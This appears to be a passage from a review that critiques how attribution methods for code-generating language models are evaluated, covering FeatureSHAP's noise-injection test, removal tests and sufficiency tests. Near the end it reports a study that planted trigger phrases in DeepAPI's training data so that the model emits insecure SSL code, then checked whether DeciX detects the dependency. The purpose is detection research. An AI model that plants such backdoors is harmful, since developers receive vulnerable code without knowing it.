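However, Vitale and colleagues measured computing requirements separately, on 400 inputs from each benchmark, with no injected features. They could have used another setting for the noise tests, which cover 3,090 retained cases across both tasks and both kinds of injection. If each case had seven features, leave-one-out scoring would need about 22,000 model runs, and exact Shapley values would need about 390,000. The larger number would take a lot of computation, but it is possible with small models and short inputs.

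The revision history suggests that the study used leave-one-out. The preprint gives the sampling ratio as 0 without explaining what that means, and Vitale and colleagues added the explanation about essential combinations in the journal version. The passage about exact values is the same in both versions, so it may be left over from an earlier plan.

The medians are also easier to explain with leave-one-out scoring than with exact values. With exact values, an injected feature's score combines many small positive and negative differences, which would rarely cancel out to exactly zero. A median of 0 in all 16 settings would therefore require the scaling step to set more than half of these scores to zero in each setting. This is possible, but leave-one-out scoring produces the zeros without relying on the scaling step.

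The paper does not make clear which coalitions the noise tests ran or how the program scaled the scores. Vitale and colleagues have made the FeatureSHAP code and the study's replication package public, and these should show both.

An adaptation of TokenSHAP on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and demonstrations, offers some indirect evidence that the limit in the published pseudocode is a misprint. The program scores the words in financial news items given to a sentiment classifier. At a sampling ratio of 0, it returns only the coalitions that lack exactly one token, and at higher ratios it adds random coalitions to these.

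The scaling step in the TokenSHAP adaptation subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides the results by the range, so the scores run from 0 to 1. Dividing these scores by their sum would give the rule assumed for FeatureSHAP. If all raw scores are equal, the program gives every token 0.5, which would become $1/n$ after the same division with $n$ tokens.

The study's TokenSHAP results also suggest that the scaling step turns low scores into zeros. In the cost study, TokenSHAP ran about 142 altered prompts per code-generation task, roughly one per token, so it must have used leave-one-out scoring. Its median noise score is 0.000 in six of the 16 settings, all with the 7B and 32B models. If tokens without influence received even an average share of the credit, an injected feature of 20 tokens would score about 0.14, so tokens whose removal leaves the output unchanged must receive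 practically nothing. FeatureSHAP builds on TokenSHAP and probably scales its scores in the same way.

Leave-one-out scoring with zero for the lowest raw score is thus the most likely reading, though not a certain one.

### Where the nonzero scores could come from

FeatureSHAP's means are not exactly 0, so the injected feature did not score zero in every case. At least one step of the argument must therefore fail in some cases.

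The effect sizes suggest that FeatureSHAP's errors are mostly moderate scores in a sizeable minority of cases, rather than a few complete failures. The highest mean score for the injected feature, 0.049, comes from the 3B model on summarisation with nonsensical injection, which has 159 cases. If FeatureSHAP had given the injected feature all the credit in 5% of these cases and none in the rest, the mean would be about right, but Cliff's delta against random scores would be -0.9, not the reported -0.7. Scores near the chance level in about 28% of cases would produce both the mean and the delta, as would smaller scores in somewhat more cases.

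One possible cause is variation in the model's output, which greedy decoding only partly removes. Step 4 assumes that the model returns the same text when given the original input again. If the model renames a variable on the second run, the similarity falls below 1 and the injected feature can receive credit. GPT-4.1-nano, which runs on OpenAI's servers, has FeatureSHAP's highest mean in three of the four combinations of task and injection. The Qwen models could vary too, because a server that processes several prompts together may round its calculations slightly differently each time.

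The splitter could also fail to isolate the injected feature. If it runs again on the altered prompt, it may join the injected sentence to a neighbouring requirement or cut it in two, so removing the resulting feature would not restore the original prompt. For summarisation, a line of nonsense makes the function invalid Python, and a parser that tries to recover from the error may attach some of the words to the next statement. Vitale and colleagues do not say whether they split the altered input again or kept the boundaries from the injection step.

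Small differences in spacing would have a similar effect. If the program inserts a sentence with a line break and later removes only the sentence, an extra blank line remains, which can change a model's output.

Removing any single feature might also leave the output unchanged, for example when a short function's name, comments and body all convey the same information. All raw scores would then be equal, and a program that divides the credit evenly in such cases would give the injected feature $1/n$, the same as the expected random score.

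Finally, the noise tests may have used more coalitions than the sampling ratio implies. If so, some of the nonzero scores would be correct Shapley values, as in the example with the repeated instruction.

The individual scores could help distinguish these causes, because equal shares would appear as scores of exactly $1/n$. The means and medians in the paper are not enough.

### Why TokenSHAP has no such guarantee

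TokenSHAP removes only one token of the injected feature at a time, so it never recreates the original prompt, and the filter has not tested any of the altered prompts it produces.

The study of computing requirements used about 142 altered prompts for an average of seven features, or roughly 20 tokens per feature. To score an injected feature of that length, TokenSHAP compares the outputs for 20 damaged versions of it. If each deletion had an independent 5% chance of changing the output, at least one would do so in 64% of cases, and the feature would receive some credit. FeatureSHAP makes only one comparison, and the filter has already fixed its result.

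Vitale and colleagues interpret FeatureSHAP's lower noise scores as confirming the advantage of feature-level attribution over token-level methods. But the filter favours FeatureSHAP because both work with whole features. A different filter could favour TokenSHAP by keeping a case only if deleting any single token of the injected feature left the output unchanged. TokenSHAP would then score zero by construction, while FeatureSHAP would delete the whole feature, which this filter would not have tested.

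This doesn't mean that token-level scores are better. TokenSHAP's noise score is at least not known in advance, but it measures how sensitive the model is to damage within an irrelevant sentence. A developer deciding whether to delete the sentence would find a score for the whole sentence, which FeatureSHAP provides, more useful. FeatureSHAP also needs less computation, with or without the filter.

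### The case for the filter

Vitale and colleagues chose exact match so that the injection could not affect the output at all, including what the code does and how it is written. They also describe a low noise score as necessary but not sufficient for correct attributions.

This argument holds for methods that do not compute their scores by deleting the same features. A gradient method or a language model such as GPT-5-mini can give the injected feature any score, regardless of the filter's result. The filter therefore provides an independent standard for judging these methods, at least for the effect of removing that feature from the full input. The original test by Horovicz and Goldshmidt had no such standard.

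For leave-one-out scoring, the test is better understood as a check on the implementation. A feature that should score zero may get a different score if the splitter misplaces a boundary, the model's output varies or the program handles equal scores badly. FeatureSHAP's low averages suggest that these problems have limited effects in the retained cases. That is a much weaker claim than saying that FeatureSHAP recognises irrelevant inputs.

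A stricter filter would not remove the overlap. An evaluator could check that the injected feature changes nothing in any coalition, but a feature that passed this check would be a null player, so its exact Shapley value would be zero by construction.

The test could still compare exact Shapley values with leave-one-out scores on the cases that pass the current filter. If the exact values were also close to zero, the injected features would have little influence in smaller coalitions as well. This would be a finding about the models, because the filter does not guarantee it.

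### The limitations that the study reports

Vitale and colleagues discuss several threats to the validity of their results, most of which concern the choice of features and comparators. They do not discuss the overlap between the filter and leave-one-out scoring.

Features that make sense to developers may not correspond to what a model relies on, since it may respond to statistical cues, word fragments or positions that cross feature boundaries. Dividing the input differently would also change the attributions, because the features are the players in the Shapley calculation. Very large features can hide the effect of a detail, while very small ones bring back the instability of token-level scores. The scores also apply only to a particular input, because adding or reordering features in the prompt can redistribute the credit among them.

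Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that other comparators might produce different attributions. They did not test this because they would have had to repeat the whole procedure for each one. In the preprint, they warn more specifically that CodeBLEU may fail to detect that two programs behave identically, and that BERTScore may fail to detect a valid paraphrase or give a high score for superficial overlap. These problems affect the scores of the original features but should hardly affect the noise score under leave-one-out, because identical outputs have the highest similarity under any sensible comparator.

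Another stated concern is that Shapley values can be distorted by spreading importance across related parts of an input, such as a function's documentation, declaration and body. At a sampling ratio of 0, these parts would more likely receive too little importance, because leave-one-out scoring undervalues redundant parts.

Vitale and colleagues also point out that their results are narrow in scope, covering two benchmarks, one programming language and two model families. They do not claim that the attributions match the models' internal decision-making, and they limit their causal claims to what the injection tests support.

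### Replications and newer models

There seem to be no independent replications of these noise tests and no results for newer models. The journal version adds methods and analyses to the preprint but no further models, so the evidence still comes from Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano, which date from 2024 and 2025.

Repeating the test on a newer model would provide little information about FeatureSHAP if the test uses leave-one-out scoring, because the filter would again produce a low noise score as long as the model's output is stable. The number of cases that pass the filter would be more informative, because it shows how often irrelevant text changes what a model writes. Fewer cases might pass with models that reason at length before answering, since an injected sentence has more chances to alter the reasoning.

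A more useful replication would start with the 3,090 cases that Vitale and colleagues retained. Running each original input twice would show how much the output varies, and recording the feature boundaries would show whether FeatureSHAP removed exactly the injected text. Scoring the same cases with all coalitions would then show how much of the low score for noise remains when the filter no longer determines it.

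## Whether a method also finds the inputs that matter

In a sorting prompt with three real requirements and one injected sentence, for example, a method can give the injected sentence no credit and still rank the real requirements wrongly.

| Sentence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a function that sorts a list of numbers | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2. Put the largest number first | 0.3 | 0.3 |
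| 3. Leave out any duplicates | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves... (injected) | 0 | 0 |

Both methods have a perfect noise score of 0, but they rank the real sentences in opposite orders, so at most one ranking can be right.

In the abstract of *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale and colleagues claim "higher fidelity than baseline methods" for FeatureSHAP. However, they compare it with other methods only on injected features and computing requirements, and they call low noise scores necessary but not sufficient. They leave for future work tests of whether high-scoring features matter, such as deleting those features or altering the model's internal activations.

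Their advice to developers depends on those checks. They suggest rewording the features with the highest scores and deleting those with little influence to shorten prompts without losing accuracy. A noise score of 0 doesn't show that these deletions are safe. In the earlier example, two equivalent sorting instructions each had a leave-one-out score of 0, but a developer who deleted both would lose the sort order.

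### A removal test for code generation

A removal test deletes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the output changes. For a prompt, it could work as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, with no injected text, and keep the output.
2. Score the features and rank them.
3. Delete the $k$ highest-ranked features, run the model again, and record the change, which is 1 minus the similarity to the original output.
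4. Delete random sets of $k$ features and average the changes.
5. Subtract the random average from the change in step 3, and repeat this for many prompts and several values of $k$.

Random deletion is needed as a comparison because almost any deletion changes the output. Retraining on the shortened prompts, as ROAR did with altered images, would be impractical for a large language model.

The following invented results are for the three real sentences, with $k=2$.

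| Sentences deleted | Chosen by | Words deleted | Similarity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | method A | 14 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | neither | 13 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | method B | 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A random pair produces an average change of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for method A's pair and 0.3 for method B's. Method B therefore does worse than chance despite its perfect noise score. One prompt is weak evidence, because a random choice would pick method A's pair one time in three.

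This test has to exclude the injected zebra sentence. Otherwise, random sets would sometimes waste a deletion on it, and a method could beat them merely by avoiding it, which the noise score already measures.

Deleting only one feature would also tell us little about a leave-one-out method. Such a method gives its highest score to the feature whose removal leaves the lowest similarity, $s_{\min}$. If $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all single deletions, the method's advantage over random deletion is

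$$(1-s_{\min})-(1-\bar{s})=\bar{s}-s_{\min}\ge 0$$

When the test deletes only one input, the method can't do worse than the random baseline, because the test repeats the method's own calculation, much as the exact-match filter does for injected features. With two or more deletions, the model receives prompts that the method has not tried. Measuring the change with unit tests instead of CodeBLEU would also make the test more independent of the method.

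### Matching the amount of deleted text

In the table of invented results, method A deletes 14 words and method B deletes 9. A method could beat random deletion just by selecting long features, so the random sets should contain about as much text as the set the method selects.

This can be difficult with a short prompt. The file-searching description used earlier has nine features of 2 to 22 words, which form 36 pairs. If a method ranked the two longest features highest, deleting them would remove 40 words, whereas deleting a random pair would remove about 25 on average. Only two other pairs are within three words of 40. An evaluator could pool results over many prompts or add the longest-feature rule as a second baseline.

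How a test measures change also matters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deletion test that keeps the original response fixed and measures how far the response's log probability falls as the test removes the highest-ranked tokens. It warns that results depend on whether the test masks tokens or replaces them, so the test needs to handle tokens the same way for every method. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) uses log probability to produce the attribution scores themselves. For models that turn building regulations into Python scripts, it deletes each word of a rule, apart from common words such as "the", and records the change in the script's log probability. This measure detects effects too small to change the generated code, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

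Removal tests use only the order of the scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes random scores among the methods it compares on text classification and question answering. The paper acknowledges that because its own method spreads credit over many words, a little noise can swap their order and change which ones the test deletes first. The same could happen with a prompt whose features score 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19.

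The reverse test deletes the lowest-ranked features, which should change the output less than random deletions do. It would directly check the advice about shortening prompts and expose a method that gives a score of zero to both copies of a repeated instruction.

### Deleting statements from a function

The same steps apply to code summarisation, with statements in place of sentences and BERTScore in place of CodeBLEU. However, broken syntax can itself change the summary.

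The averaging function's four features form six pairs. Deleting any of the three pairs that include the declaration leaves code that Python cannot parse, while deleting any of the other three leaves valid syntax. If a method ranks the declaration first, deleting its top two features always breaks the program, but deleting a random pair does so only half the time. The method could then beat random deletion even if its second choice was poor.

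This concern is realistic because the declaration received almost half of the credit in one of Vitale and colleagues' survey examples. A fairer comparison would use only random pairs that also include the declaration, but it would test only the second input the method ranks.

A test could instead replace features rather than delete them. The declaration could become `def f(xs):`, which hides the function's informative name but keeps the code valid. Other statements could become `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Vitale and colleagues propose a similar approach for future work, which uses the syntax tree to mask features while keeping the code valid. Every method and every random set would need the same replacements.

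Deleting a line can have side effects even if the remaining code is syntactically valid. *DCE-LLM* (2025), a method for finding dead code, scores each line by the effect of deleting it. The paper notes that removing working code can make other lines dead by cutting the references to them. In the averaging function, deleting the `return` statement leaves a loop that computes an unused total. The summary might change because the result is missing or because the loop now looks pointless, and the test would attribute both effects to the deleted statement.

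### DeciX and random token removal

In *DeciX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran removal tests on three code-generation models and included random selection as a baseline. DeepAPI turns an English request into a sequence of library calls, a version of CodeBERT translates Java into C#, and PyGPT2 completes Python code.

DeciX makes 500 altered copies of an input, each with 20% of its tokens replaced at random. For every output token, it then fits a statistical model that predicts whether the token survives, given which input tokens are intact and whether the preceding output token survived. The preceding token is included because generated code depends on earlier output. A closing bracket, for example, depends heavily on the opening one. Finally, DeciX reassigns the credit given to earlier output tokens to the input tokens.

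One test removes tokens in order of importance until the output changes. If the ranking is good, the output should change after few removals. The table gives the average number of removals.

| Method | DeepAPI | CodeBERT | PyGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.10 | 13.42 | 9.07 |
| LEMNA | 5.87 | 12.92 | 11.72 |
| SHAP | 4.35 | 12.42 | 8.03 |
| LIME | 4.14 | 12.32 | 7.06 |
| DeciX | 2.56 | 11.49 | 5.55 |
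| AttCAT | not applicable | 11.32 | 4.98 |

LIME and LEMNA use a simpler model to approximate a model's behaviour near one input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. AttCAT uses the model's internal features, gradients and attention weights, so it can't explain a model that is available only through its inputs and outputs.

DeciX needed 38% fewer removals than random selection on DeepAPI and 39% fewer on PyGPT2, but only 14% fewer on CodeBERT. The gain on CodeBERT may be small because a translation depends on most of the input, so almost any deletion eventually affects it.

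On DeepAPI, none of the three established methods beat random selection, though Chen and colleagues remark on this only for LEMNA. The gaps for LIME and SHAP are small and are reported without any estimate of variation, so it is safer to call these methods "no better than random" than "worse". The result is also little evidence about Shapley values in general, because Chen and colleagues gave the methods token ID numbers, which are unrelated to the tokens' meaning. They blame this for LEMNA's poor performance.

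A second test replaces 10% to 90% of the input tokens, starting with the most important, and counts how many output tokens stay the same. DeciX again beat random selection and the other methods that need no access to the model's internals, while LEMNA and LIME sometimes did worse than random. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The count compares tokens position by position, so one extra token near the start of the output can make everything after it count as changed. The test may also favour methods that, like DeciX, learn from inputs with random replacements, because it makes the same kind of replacement. The combinations of replaced tokens are mostly new, however, so the result is not fixed in advance.

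The first test has a different weakness, because it ends at any change in the output, however small. A ranking that quickly altered one variable name would do better than one that took an extra deletion to remove the program's main operation. Measuring how much the output changes after a fixed number of deletions would avoid this.

### Inputs that are sufficient on their own

Removal tests show whether the output depends on the top-ranked features. Another test keeps only those features and checks whether they are enough to reproduce the output. In one such test, Chen and colleagues kept the 20% of tokens that DeciX ranked highest and replaced the rest with random tokens. This preserved about 60% of the output tokens for PyGPT2, 32% for DeepAPI and 14% for CodeBERT.

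Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, search directly for a small sufficient input. They use delta debugging, which software engineers developed to shrink an input that triggers a bug:

1. Divide the program into parts.
2. Try each part alone, and the program without each part.
3. If a shorter version gives the same prediction, continue from that version.
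4. If none does, divide the program into smaller parts and try again.
5. Stop when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction.

Rabin and colleagues studied small specialised models that predate today's language models for code. Two of the models predicted the name of a Java method from its body, and two looked for wrongly used variables in Python. On average, delta debugging removed 61% to 62% of the tokens in the first task and 89% to 94% of the removable tokens in the second, without changing the prediction. In one example, a method that sets up an Android screen shrank to little more than a call to `onCreate`. This was still enough for the model to predict the name `onCreate`, although a human reader might also have used the evidence about Android.

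The experiments did not compare these reductions with random deletions, though other figures in the paper suggest the comparison would be informative. In the method-name task, the search tried about 350 shortened programs per input. About 37 of these could be parsed, and about 34 of those gave the original prediction. If nine out of ten valid deletions leave the prediction unchanged, a large reduction may reflect the model's tolerance of missing code as much as the importance of what remains.

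Rabin and colleagues compared the surviving tokens with the same number of tokens that received high attention, a set of weights inside the model. The average overlap was 64% and 73% for the two method-name models. If the reduced program keeps 38% of the tokens, a random selection of the same size would contain about 38% of the surviving ones. The observed overlap is well above this rough figure, so the two measures agree to some extent, but comparing 64% with zero would overstate the agreement.

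Delta debugging also stops at a version that it can't shorten by one token, but that version may not be the shortest or the only one. If two lines provide the same clue, the search may delete either one. The deleted line was unnecessary once the other remained, but it may still have influenced the original prediction.

CodeQ, described in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025), builds a sufficient set from the opposite direction. It starts with no input tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the output token being explained. It stops when the model predicts that token, and the selected tokens form the rationale. Because models are not used to inputs with missing tokens, Palacio, Khati and colleagues first trained theirs further on code with half of the words randomly dropped.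 This makes such inputs less unfamiliar to the model, but the explanations then describe the retrained model.

The analysis covered 12,000 sequences generated by codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters. Indentation, punctuation and other tokens with little meaning were among the most frequent in the rationales. Palacio and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model may rely on meaningless patterns.

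Palacio and colleagues don't compare the rationales with random sets of tokens. Indentation and punctuation are common in Python, so random sets would contain many of these tokens too. The finding would be stronger if they appeared more often in rationales than in random sets of the same size. Palacio and colleagues also state that they assume the rationales reflect the model's decisions. The procedure guarantees only that the selected tokens are sufficient for the retrained model, and a different set might also be sufficient.

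### Planting a requirement that matters

An evaluator can also reverse the injection test by adding text that is known to influence the output. Suppose the evaluator adds the sentence "Raise a ValueError if the list is empty" to the sorting prompt. They run the model with and without the sentence, call both functions with an empty list, and keep the case only if the function generated with the sentence is the only one that raises the error. The sentence has then been shown to affect the output, so a sound method should give it some credit.

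Random scores again rank the planted sentence first with probability $1/n$. However, the correct score is harder to determine than for an irrelevant sentence. The planted requirement may add two lines to a ten-line function, while deleting "Write a function that sorts a list of numbers" could change the whole function. Under CodeBLEU, a low but positive score for the planted sentence might therefore be right.

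A narrower payoff makes the expected result clearer. For example, the comparator could return 1 if the function raises the error on an empty list and 0 otherwise. The planted sentence should then receive a large share, and a requirement about sort order should receive little or none. Leave-one-out scoring, though, is certain to rank the planted sentence first or tied for first, because the cases were selected so that the payoff is 0 without it. This version is therefore useful mainly for other scoring methods.

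Two variations would be more demanding:

- **Plant the requirement twice in different words.** Deleting either sentence leaves the error in place, and deleting both removes it, so leave-one-out scoring would miss both.
- **Plant an odd instruction that the model follows**, such as "Call the first variable zebra". The exact-match filter discards such cases, although they are where FeatureSHAP and GPT-5-mini should differ most.

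Chen and colleagues planted relevant inputs by adding examples to DeepAPI's training data that linked trigger phrases to vulnerable code. One phrase, "Create a SSL connection", was linked to code that used an outdated and insecure version of the SSL protocol. After training, they used DeciX to score 1,000 pairs of trigger and vulnerable-code tokens and 1,000 ordinary pairs of input and output tokens.

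For both trigger phrases tested, the average score was 0.35 for the planted pairs and 0.02 for the ordinary ones. DeciX therefore detects a strong dependence when there is one. The comparison is easy, because most input tokens have little to do with any particular output token and an ordinary pair should usually score near zero. The experiment has no results for random scores or other attribution methods. The planted scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, so some trigger tokens probably received little credit. This may be correct if the rest of the phrase was enough to activate the trigger.

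### Comparing scores with people's judgements

Vitale and colleagues asked 37 people, recruited through their academic network, to judge FeatureSHAP's scores for real features. The participants included 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry. Each participant saw six examples produced with GPT-4.1-nano, three for each task, with higher-scoring features highlighted in darker shades.

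For faithfulness, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important for producing the output. They also answered questions about whether the highlighting helped them understand the output or decide whether to accept it. The overall median was 4 for faithfulness and usefulness on both tasks, though the second code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. The middle half of the ratings mostly ranged from 3 to 5.

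These ratings show that participants generally found the explanations plausible and helpful. But they could not see what the model would have written without a highlighted feature and had to judge its importance from the text, so their agreement is not evidence that the feature influenced the model. One participant also worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and neglected the others, which is a risk even if the scores are accurate.

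The survey had no equivalent of a random baseline. Vitale and colleagues could have shown some participants the same percentages shuffled among the features. If shuffled highlighting also received a median rating of 4, the ratings would reflect the appeal of highlighting in general. They could also have asked participants to choose the important features before seeing any scores, because a highlight can affect what a reader considers important. In Palacio and colleagues' survey, participants first picked the tokens they thought were responsible for a prediction and only later rated CodeQ's explanations.

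Other researchers have recorded what programmers attend to. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues compared SHAP scores with eye-tracking data from people summarising code and found no statistically significant relationship. Kou and colleagues (2023) compared the attention of language models and programmers in code generation and found them consistently misaligned.

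Neither result shows that the attribution scores were wrong. Programmers and models may use different parts of the same function, and an accurate method should then disagree with the eye-tracking data. A faulty method could also agree with it. If a model relied on a function's name while programmers read the loop, a method that wrongly credited the loop would match the programmers. Testing more programmers would not reveal this error, but deleting the loop and rerunning the model would.
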